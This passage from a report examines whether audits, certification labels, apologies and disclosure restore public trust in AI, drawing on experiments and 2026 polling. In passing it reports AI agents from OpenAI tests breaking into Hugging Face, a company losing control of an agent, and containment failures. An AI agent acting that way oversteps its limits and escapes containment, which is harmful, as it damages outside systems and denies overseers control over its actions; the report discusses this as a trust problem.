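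These results show how people want AI to be governed, but not whether they would trust it afterwards. In the Quinnipiac University Poll survey, at least 60% of respondents must have both supported the standards and distrusted the companies' leaders (86 + 74 − 100). They might support standards because standards would reassure them, or only because they are worried. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology companies and support for regulation, so people's trust in those companies doesn't show which explanation is right either.

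### Putting a label on an imaginary system

A certification label is a simple way to tell the public that a system has passed an audit. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) asked 302 people in Switzerland how much they would trust AI in a high-stakes situation, such as a medical diagnosis, and in a low-stakes one, such as music recommendations. They then introduced an existing label, which requires an outside audit against 35 criteria, and asked people to rate the same systems again as if each had earned the label.

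With a label, trust in the high-stakes systems rose from 49.4 to 58.5 on a scale from 0 to 100. Trust in the low-stakes systems rose by 6.6 points from 66.7. People therefore still trusted a labelled system for diagnosis or hiring less than an unlabelled one for choosing music.

The survey had no comparison group. The same people gave both ratings, with questions about the label in between, so they could easily guess what the researchers expected. While 81% preferred an AI system with a label, only 55% agreed that this label addressed their concerns. In separate interviews with 12 people, some complained that the label did not cover how accurate a system was, and warned that it could lead to blind trust.

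de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided the problem of repeated ratings by assigning people at random to see a label or not. In their first two experiments, people read about MyJob, an invented program that decides which job applicants get an interview. The third experiment used MyJob for some people and an invented music service for others. One version of the label was a plain seal, while a more detailed version listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI. People rated the system's competence from 1 to 7, among other things.

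| Experiment | People | Label | Rise in trust | Rise as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues, high stakes | 302 | Existing Swiss label | 9.1 points | 9% |
| Scharowski and colleagues, low stakes | 302 | Existing Swiss label | 6.6 points | 7% |
| de Almeida and colleagues, first | 128 | Plain | 0.95 points | 16% |
| de Almeida and colleagues, second | 232 | Plain | 2.06 points | 34% |
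| de Almeida and colleagues, second | 232 | Detailed | 2.63 points | 44% |
| de Almeida and colleagues, third | 846 | Detailed | 0.79 points | 13% |

The label raised trust in every experiment, but by very different amounts. The plain label had more than twice the effect in the second experiment as in the first, although the researchers recruited participants the same way for both, through social media and direct messages. In the third experiment, the detailed label had less than a third of its earlier effect. That experiment is probably the best guide, because its sample was the largest and roughly matched the British population in age, gender and ethnicity.

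MyJob did not exist, so nobody had audited it. People who saw the label couldn't have been responding to the quality of the program or the audit, so a worthless certificate with the same wording would presumably have worked just as well. The Gujarat pollution study showed that an auditor's pass can be almost worthless.

### What happens to systems without a label?

A label on one system can also lower people's ratings of systems without one. In their third experiment, de Almeida and colleagues asked participants to rate two systems. Half saw one labelled and one unlabelled system, and the other half saw two unlabelled systems. Those who saw a labelled system rated the competence of the unlabelled one at 3.92 on average, compared with 4.21 in the other group. They were also less willing to use it, by a similar margin.

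Both groups knew that labels existed and that the second system had not received one. The difference therefore came from having seen a certified system first.

Whether this loss of trust is justified depends on how many systems the auditor examines. Take the earlier example of 1,000 systems, of which 700 are sound, and an auditor who passes 95% of the sound ones and 50% of the unsound ones. If the auditor examines every system, 185 end up without a label, and only 35 of those (19%) are sound. A buyer should then avoid unlabelled systems. But if the auditor examines only 100 systems, chosen at random, nearly all the unlabelled ones were never audited. About 69% of them are sound, so a buyer should trust them almost as much as before.

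Companies with good systems have more reason to apply for labels, so buyers should probably trust unlabelled systems a little less, even when labels are rare. But a small company may have a sound system and no money for an audit. A certifier could help buyers by publishing which companies applied and which failed. Otherwise, a missing label is as hard to interpret as a missing hiring audit in New York.

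### When a certified system makes mistakes

In all these experiments, people rated a system they had only read about. But in a 2026 study led by Magdalena Wischnewski, 644 people worked online with an AI system that identified bacterial infestations, according to OwnYourAI's summary, *Certified But Imperfect*. The researchers compared certified with uncertified systems, and reliable with unreliable ones. They measured trust and vigilance (how closely people meant to watch the system) before and after use.

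Before people used the system, the certificate raised trust, as the other experiments would suggest. Average trust was 3.53 for certified systems and 3.19 for uncertified ones, a difference of about 11%. Vigilance was about 5% lower for certified systems. Lower vigilance would save effort if the certificate were accurate, but if it were mistaken, people would be less likely to notice the system's first errors.

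After people had used the system, the certificate no longer had a direct effect on trust or vigilance. The system's reliability during use mattered most. This suggests that people can correct a false impression once they see how a system performs.

The certificate still affected trust indirectly. When a certified system performed badly, people were more disappointed than they were by an uncertified one, and this disappointment lowered their trust. Suppose people expect an uncertified system to be right 75 times out of 100 and a certified one 85 times, but both are right only 60 times. The uncertified system falls short by 15 and the certified one by 25. If each point of disappointment lowers trust by half a point, trust in the certified system falls by five points more.

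Even after that extra loss, the certified system may still be trusted more than the uncertified one, because it started with more trust. But the risk of losing more trust gives companies a reason not to seek a certificate for a product they know is weak, as long as customers will find out that it is. In many of the cases where certification matters most, customers won't find out. A job applicant rejected by software seldom learns whether the software was wrong, and a patient who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar illness may not learn whether its answer was wrong for months, if ever. A certificate is therefore likely to affect trust for longest where people can't check the system themselves, which is also where a mistaken certificate can do the most harm.

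In the same study, people followed a system's correct advice more often when the system was certified. This effect was larger for unreliable systems, even though people found unreliable certified systems the most disappointing. Perhaps the certificate kept people from dismissing the system after a few mistakes, so they still accepted its good advice.

OwnYourAI describes this as more appropriate reliance, but its summary doesn't report how often people followed wrong advice. Without that rate, it is unclear whether the certificate improved people's judgment or just made them agree with the system more often, as many explanations do.

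OwnYourAI sells AI consulting to companies, and its summary omits the rating scale and the size of the effects after use. The direction of the results is therefore more informative than the exact numbers. The study is still valuable because it observed people's decisions as well as their opinions and included systems that did not deserve their certificate.

### Does it matter who issues the certificate?

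Although some experiments have found that certificates raise trust, an earlier study, *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), found that seals generally made no difference. Trust did rise among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. These people may also be more trusting in general, so this doesn't prove that a better-known issuer would help.

The result may help explain why the labels for MyJob worked so well. In the third experiment, de Almeida and colleagues told people that a specialised foundation had awarded the label after a panel of experts checked the system against criteria proposed by a European Commission expert group. Participants may have been responding to the foundation, the experts or the Commission rather than to the label itself. If so, a label from a new, unknown certifier should have a smaller effect, and a label from one that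 the public distrusts may have none.

People also seem to care whether the auditor is independent. In a separate survey experiment with 3,002 people, respondents rewarded companies for having their AI audited but valued self-audits less than external ones. This makes sense, given how often self-checking failed at Boeing. But the public can't easily see the finer differences between external audits. METR's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI both count as independent assessment, although the Anthropic agreement gives METR much more freedom.

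### What voters want from an election audit

Research on elections has more directly compared how the auditor's identity and the audit's findings affect confidence. After many American elections, officials or contractors recheck a sample of the ballots to see whether the first count was right. In *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues (2023) ran several experiments on 2,000 Americans to find out which features of these audits make people more confident in the result.

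In one experiment, all participants read that a Democrat had won a presidential election. Some also read that an audit had confirmed the result, and some of those read that the audit had changed the vote total by either 0.02% or 1%. Mentioning the audit alone had no measurable effect on confidence. Adding either figure slightly raised confidence that the right candidate had won, but not confidence that the election was secure or that officials had counted the votes as intended.

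Even this small effect may be due to chance. Two of the study's nine comparisons were statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If audits had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 37% chance of at least one significant result. The information people received explained less than 1% of the differences in their confidence.

A conjoint experiment in the same survey produced clearer results. People chose which of two invented counties had the more reliable election, based on randomly varied details such as these:

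| Feature of the audit | Versions | Effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Availability of results | Public, given to the media, or withheld | Highest when public, lowest when withheld |
| Share of votes checked | 1%, 5% or 10% | Higher when auditors checked more |
| Who did the audit | Local officials, state officials or an outside contractor | Higher with a contractor |
| Difference from the first count | 0, 10 or 100 ballots | No consistent effect |

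The researchers chose small differences because real audits rarely find larger ones. Within this range, who did the audit and how they did it mattered more than what they found. This may be reasonable, because if a hundred miscounted ballots don't change the winner, a voter can sensibly ignore them and ask whether the auditors would have reported a serious problem.

An election audit can confirm who won, but AI audits rarely offer such a simple conclusion, because there is no similarly clear point at which a model's faults are small enough to ignore. Two versions of IBM's software had error rates of 34.7% and 17.0% for darker-skinned women, a difference that matters to anyone who depends on the software. If people judged AI audits only by who carried them out, they might trust both versions equally. A pass mark set in advance could help by giving the public one clear result to look for.

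Republicans and independents strongly preferred outside contractors to election officials as auditors, but Democrats trusted contractors less. Jaffe and colleagues link this to disputed reviews of the 2020 election in Arizona and Wisconsin, where Republican politicians had hired outsiders to re-examine the vote. A few bitterly contested audits may therefore have damaged the reputation of outside auditors in general. AI auditors might avoid this, since Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between people's position on the left or right and their support for AI regulation, though a few partisan fights over audits could create one.

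### O'Neill's doubts about accountability

The British philosopher Onora O'Neill questioned the idea of restoring trust through accountability in her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, *A Question of Trust*. British institutions had responded to a supposed crisis of trust with more audits, targets and published performance figures. O'Neill argued that these measures need not make people more trusting and can even spread suspicion. They can also push professionals to meet targets at the expense of the people they serve.

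O'Neill was also sceptical about transparency. Publishing more information doesn't help people who can't judge it, and a dishonest organisation can publish a great deal and still deceive the public. She wanted "intelligent accountability", in which informed, independent people examine an institution's work and report on it in a way that others can assess. The aim is to help people place their trust well, which may mean withholding it.

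The experiments only partly support her doubts about whether accountability produces trust. Labels raised trust in every experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, even when they gave no details. But news of an election audit had no effect by itself, and most of the seals that Wischnewski and colleagues tested did not change trust either.

Her concern about badly placed trust fits the evidence better. The MyJob label made people more trusting without giving them a way to judge the program. The 644 people who used the bacteria system could judge it from experience, and that experience mattered more than the certificate. Labelling some systems also made people trust unlabelled ones less, even though nobody had found fault with them, which fits her warning about suspicion.

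The election study can be reconciled with O'Neill on transparency, even though publishing the results had the largest effect. Participants read only that the results were public, and did not see them or have to interpret them. They may have thought that journalists or the losing candidate would check the figures and complain if something was wrong. That is a good reason to value publication, and it fits O'Neill's view because the public then relies on someone with the knowledge to judge.

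O'Neill also warned against relying too much on polls about trust, because people often keep using services they say they don't trust. Someone who tells a pollster that they distrust the leaders of AI companies may still ask ChatGPT for medical advice. Even if their poll answer is sincere, it is a poor guide to how carefully they will check that advice.

### From survey answers to behaviour

The label experiments by Scharowski and colleagues and de Almeida and colleagues measured what people said they would do. Scharowski and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people in such scenarios behave much as they do in real life. That may be true of some choices, but survey respondents can prefer a labelled product without paying more for it or accepting worse performance, as shoppers might have to. In hiring, the employer chooses the software, and an applicant who distrusts it can usually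 avoid it only by giving up on the job.

A field experiment with real products would be more convincing. A company could show a randomly chosen half of its new customers a summary of a genuine audit, then compare how many in each half keep using the product, how often they check its answers and how many of its mistakes they catch. The experiment would have to include products with both good and poor audit results. Otherwise it could show whether audits attract customers, but not whether they help customers tell good products from bad ones.

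Test reports need the same kind of study. Most Americans want companies to publish their safety tests, but reading the reports may not make them more confident. For example, Anthropic's disclosure of Claude Fable 5's hidden limits in the system card angered researchers and developers, apparently with good reason. But people who read system cards aren't typical of the public, so this one incident can't show how most customers would respond.

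The experiments also dealt only with audits and certificates, so they don't directly show whether interpretability, fail-safe design or red-teaming reassures the public. Each of these could affect confidence differently.

A red team's report mostly lists the ways a system failed. Voters tolerated small errors when an election audit confirmed the winner, but a red team has no similarly reassuring result to report. AISI can report that experts now need seven hours instead of ten minutes to break a system's safeguards. A security specialist would recognise this as progress, but other readers might notice only that the experts succeeded.

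People may notice fail-safe design only when it interrupts them. A driver stuck behind a stationary Waymo car can't easily tell whether it has stopped as a precaution or broken down. If enough people mistake safe stops for faults, a safer design could reduce confidence in the service. Companies might be able to prevent this by explaining each stop as it happens, and researchers could test that fairly cheaply.

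Almost no one outside the field of interpretability can check a company's claim that it has looked inside a model and found no sign of deception, so people would have to rely on the company. Wischnewski and colleagues found that people understood verification seals less than any other kind, yet wanted verification of AI systems the most. People might also welcome claims about a model's internals without understanding them, which would make it easy for a company to reassure them with weak evidence.

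## Does trust return after a failure?

The 644 people who tried the bacteria-spotting program started with no reason to distrust it, unlike the people a company has to win back after a public failure. Researchers have studied how trust recovers on a small scale, by letting a program or robot make a mistake and watching whether people use it again. Opinion polls can show that confidence has changed among the public as a whole, but seldom why.

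### Why people abandon a program that beats them

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business school applicants would do as students. A statistical model made the same forecasts more accurately. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake, which the researchers called algorithm aversion.

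In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same three researchers let people adjust a model's forecasts. In one experiment, about a third of participants chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, and about three quarters chose it when they could move each forecast by up to ten points. Much smaller adjustments worked nearly as well, so people seemed to want only some control. Participants who could adjust the forecasts also made more accurate ones, because more of them used the model.

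A later paper, *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), found that people often gave more weight to advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it. Those participants had generally not seen the algorithm fail, so the result may be compatible with earlier findings that people dislike algorithms. *Watch Me Improve* (Berger, Adam and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of seeing errors more directly. People relied equally on human and algorithmic advisers they did not know, but relied less on the algorithm than on the human after seeing both make errors. The difference disappeared when the algorithm visibly improved with experience.

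### Did the update help?

Giving people control also has a drawback, because they may assume their changes improved the system. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had people train an agent to play a simple computer game in which it collected coloured balls and avoided lava. In each of five rounds, participants corrected the agent's moves, and the software picked a new version that matched their corrections better. Some new versions played worse. Participants tended to assume their feedback had helped, although the researchers had warned them that it might not.

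One group received only a notice that the agent had changed. The others watched the old and new versions play side by side on the board they had just corrected, a random board, or a board chosen because the two versions' scores differed most on it. The last method best helped people tell good updates from bad ones, especially when the new version was worse. A company could similarly show customers where a new model does worse than the old one as well as where it does better.

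Solomon and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which simply telling people that a model had been updated helped repair their trust after a failure, and another in which users often kept their trust even when an update had made the model less accurate. Together, these findings are worrying because an update notice might restore trust whether or not the update fixed anything, much as a label raised trust in the imaginary hiring program MyJob.

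### Apologies, explanations and promises

*AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) lists 12 parts of a good apology. In its example, a waiter who is looking at a phone spills coffee on a customer's book. The waiter can say sorry, take the blame, explain what happened, promise to put the phone away and offer to replace the book. The last part is following through on the promise and the offer. The paper's review describes mixed results for apologies by machines. In one early study, an apology made people like a robot again but did less to restore their opinion of its intelligence.

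*Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of apology from a chatbot. A rote apology was just "I'm sorry", an explanatory one described how the error had happened, and an empathic one acknowledged its effect on the user. The 162 participants read about a chatbot that had given a user sexist career advice, an invented citation or the wrong time for a reservation. They compared the apologies two at a time and chose the better one.

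People generally preferred explanatory apologies, except after the sexist advice, when they preferred empathetic ones, and after the invented citation, when they had no clear preference. But every apology came with a successful correction, and nobody saw a version without an apology, so the experiment doesn't show whether any apology makes people trust the chatbot again.

Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) measured behaviour in *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair*. A robot guided 319 people through a simulated building, made a mistake, and later offered to lead them out in an emergency. An apology or a promise to do better could persuade people to follow the robot if it came during the emergency, but not if it came straight after the mistake.

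That study ended after one more decision. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) had 240 people work with a robot that made repeated mistakes and responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. None fully restored people's opinion of the robot's trustworthiness, and denials were the least effective. This is the best evidence here on whether verbal repairs still work after further errors, and it suggests that they don't work well.

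Trust can return after a period of good behaviour, but deception can prevent a full recovery. *Promises and Lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) tested this with a repeated game in which one player could pass money to another, who could share the proceeds or keep them. Players who had lost money came to trust their partner again after several rounds of fair treatment, and sooner if the partner promised to change. If the partner had also deceived them, trust never fully recovered, even after an apology, a promise and the same fair treatment.

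The game involved people rather than machines, but that may make it a better guide to how people judge a company. A long run of safe tests might win back people who fault OpenAI only for weak containment, but not those who also believe California's charge that the company misled the public.

### Confidence was falling before the break-in

Americans were becoming more negative about AI before July 2026. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on surveys with Bentley University, reports that 40% thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The share who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, but stayed above its 2023 and 2024 levels. Semafor covered the results by July 29, eight days after OpenAI admitted its role in the break-in, so Gallup probably did most or all of the interviews before the admission.

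Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then stayed between 50% and 52%. On Gallup's question, by contrast, attitudes recovered between 2023 and 2025 and then worsened again.

Gallup found that the share of Americans with little or no confidence in large technology companies rose from 24% in 2020 to 32% in 2025 and 41% in the summer of 2026, according to *Người Mỹ lo ngại về những tác động của Trí tuệ nhân tạo*, a Vietnamese news report in Văn hóa.

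The most useful series for the months after the break-in is from Reuters and Ipsos, which began asking in March whether AI was having a negative effect on society. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 36% said it was in August and 39% in September, the highest figure so far. Each poll surveyed about 1,300 people, so two results have to differ by nearly four points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The three-point increase could be real, but these two polls can't establish it.

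Polls in October and November asked other questions. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% held that view. In a poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, covered in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 57% thought AI was bad for society and 73% saw a high risk of it hacking secure computers. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026) reports that 33% had confidence in those leaders.

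| Date in 2026 | Event | Poll result |
|---|---|---|
| June 22–28 | | 52% more concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) |
| July 11–21 | Agents break into Hugging Face; OpenAI admits its role | |
| By July 29 | | 39% think AI does more harm than good (Gallup) |
| August | OpenAI pauses some training | 36% see a negative effect on society (The Straits Times) |
| September 17–20 | | 39% see a negative effect on society (The Straits Times) |
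| September 29 | White House accord | |
| October 8 | | 64% think AI is developing too fast (AP) |
| October 15 | Anthropic's agreement with METR | |
| November 16 | OpenAI's agreements with assessors; California sues OpenAI | |
| November 16–23 | | 33% have confidence in technology leaders (Pew Research Center) |

Pew's November result is low, but it does not clearly reflect opinions of AI. Fingerlakes1.com's *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026) adds that 32% had confidence in elected officials, 38% in business leaders and about 75% in the military. The question covered all technology leaders, and Pew published no earlier figure to compare it with.

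### Why the polls can't credit any one measure

None of these results shows that trust recovered. They also can't show that the accord or the assessors failed to restore it, because no question in the table has results from both before and after the accord, or from both before and after the assessors were announced. Pew began its November interviews on the day OpenAI announced its assessors and California sued the company, so even a before-and-after comparison couldn't have separated the effect of the announcement from that of the lawsuit.

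Combining different polls to fill the gaps can create a false trend. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported that 61% believed AI could threaten civilisation. In December 2025, YouGov found that 77% were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity. In October 2026, a poll for ABC News and the Washington Post found that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. On one graph, these results would look like a steep rise in fear followed by a collapse, but the third question was about a much worse outcome and a higher level of risk.

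Worry about jobs was growing at the same time. In Gallup's surveys, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 73% to 79% in a year. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that people who expect job losses are more pessimistic about AI in other ways. News coverage may also affect confidence. Ipsos found that 38% of Americans described the AI coverage they saw as mostly favourable, down from 44% a year earlier. If confidence rose next spring, a strong job market could be as good an explanation as a new audit.

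Opinion also differs between countries that use much the same products. According to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), the share of people worldwide who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. Only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. The global average was 54%. Some of Americans' distrust of AI may therefore be distrust of their institutions, which a better sandbox at OpenAI would do little to change.

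Two surveys could provide better comparisons if the pollsters repeat them. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two rounds of the same core questions, and the second ended on July 19, two days before OpenAI's admission. In December 2025, YouGov found that trust in AI had risen over the past year for 21% of respondents and fallen for 25%, which provides a baseline for judging 2026.

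Pollsters could learn more by asking about each company by name. Anthropic's agreement with METR came a month before OpenAI's, so if people noticed such agreements, confidence in Anthropic should have risen first. To separate the agreement's effect from that of other news, a pollster could describe it to a randomly chosen half of the sample before asking about trust.

### What happened with modified food and nuclear power?

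Genetically modified food has lacked public confidence for decades. According to an opinion article in IPS Journal, the share of Americans who considered it safe fell from 37% in 2014 to 27% in 2020, although about 88% of surveyed scientists thought it was safe. The fall is less dramatic than it looks because Pew, which ran both surveys of the public, let people answer in 2020 that they did not know enough to judge, and about a third did. The share who called the food unsafe also fell, from 57% to 38%.

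Still, modified food has been on sale since the 1990s, and the US National Academies found no good evidence in 2016 that it was riskier to eat than other food. But only 27% of Americans were convinced, which suggests that a clean record doesn't restore trust by itself. Shoppers can't observe that record, so they have to believe the companies and regulators who report it. IPS Journal has a similar explanation for why the share of Americans who considered vaccines extremely important fell from 64% in 2001 to 40% in 2024. It argues that people lost trust in the institutions behind vaccines, rather than learning anything new about the vaccines.

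American support for nuclear power recovered. In Gallup's surveys, 62% favoured it in 2010, the year before the Fukushima disaster in Japan. Support was down to 44% in 2016 and back up to 61% in 2025. The years without another major accident may have helped. But support was lowest five years after Fukushima, when fuel was cheap, and Gallup linked that low to petrol prices more than to safety. People may have become more willing to accept the risk because they wanted the electricity.

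Public support can recover too late to help the industry, as it did in Germany. After Fukushima, the German government decided to close the country's nuclear plants, and the last three shut in April 2023. By then, after a year of high energy prices, 59% of Germans said in a poll for the broadcaster ARD that the decision was wrong.

### Visible reform or a clean record

Experiments give more support to the view that only years without a failure restore trust than to the view that companies can win it back by visibly changing how they work. In the money game, fair treatment over many rounds restored trust. Verbal repairs became less effective when the robot kept making mistakes. In the bacteria study, too, people's experience of the program mattered more than its certificate.

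However, a clean record takes a long time to become good evidence of improvement. Suppose a developer's tests cause one serious break-in a year on average, at random times. The chance of a year without one is about 37%, so a single quiet year could easily be luck. The chance of three quiet years in a row is about 5%, but by then the developer would have replaced its models several times, and the record would partly describe systems no longer in use.

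Reform can happen sooner than a track record can build up, and it gives outsiders something to check in the meantime. But people may accept the announcement in place of the repair, as they did with update notices. In the money game, a promise sped up the recovery of trust, but the partner still had to behave fairly. A company could combine reform with a track record by announcing a change and then letting an outside assessor publish, every few months, the number of containment failures and test runs. The public could then follow a record it cannot observe for itself.

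### Does it pay to disclose a fault?

A company that publishes such figures will sometimes have to publish bad ones, which may lower trust at first. Participants in *Algorithm Aversion* avoided the model because they had seen it make errors, even though it was still the better forecaster.

Hiding a failure can damage trust more than admitting it if the failure later comes to light. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on trust in people and organisations that used AI in their work. Admitting it lowered trust, but having someone else reveal it lowered trust further. This is only indirect evidence, because using AI is not a fault in the same sense as losing control of an agent. A closer example is Cruise, which lost its permit partly for not telling its regulator about the car's pullover manoeuvre.

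Whether a company discloses a fault depends on the chance of being found out. Suppose that disclosing the fault lowers trust in the company by 10 points, and that exposure by someone else lowers it by 25. A company that cares only about trust will keep quiet if the chance of exposure is below 10/25, or 40%. An assessor who sees internal records and can publish without permission raises that chance and makes disclosure the better choice. An assessor who can't report on internal models, as in Transluce's agreement with OpenAI, raises it much less.

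Hospitals offer some evidence that disclosing a failure need not do lasting damage to trust. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) studied the University of Michigan's hospitals, which had begun telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when they were at fault. Monthly lawsuits per 100,000 patient visits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. However, the study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan for part of that time. Patients who didn't sue may still have distrusted the hospitals, or may simply have accepted the money. People harmed by an AI company's tests would probably want compensation too, which a technical report does not provide.

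If disclosure lowers trust before raising it, polls taken within a few months will make honest companies look as though they chose badly. Michigan's researchers had years of data from before and after the change, but the oldest assessor agreement was less than six weeks old when Pew finished its November survey.
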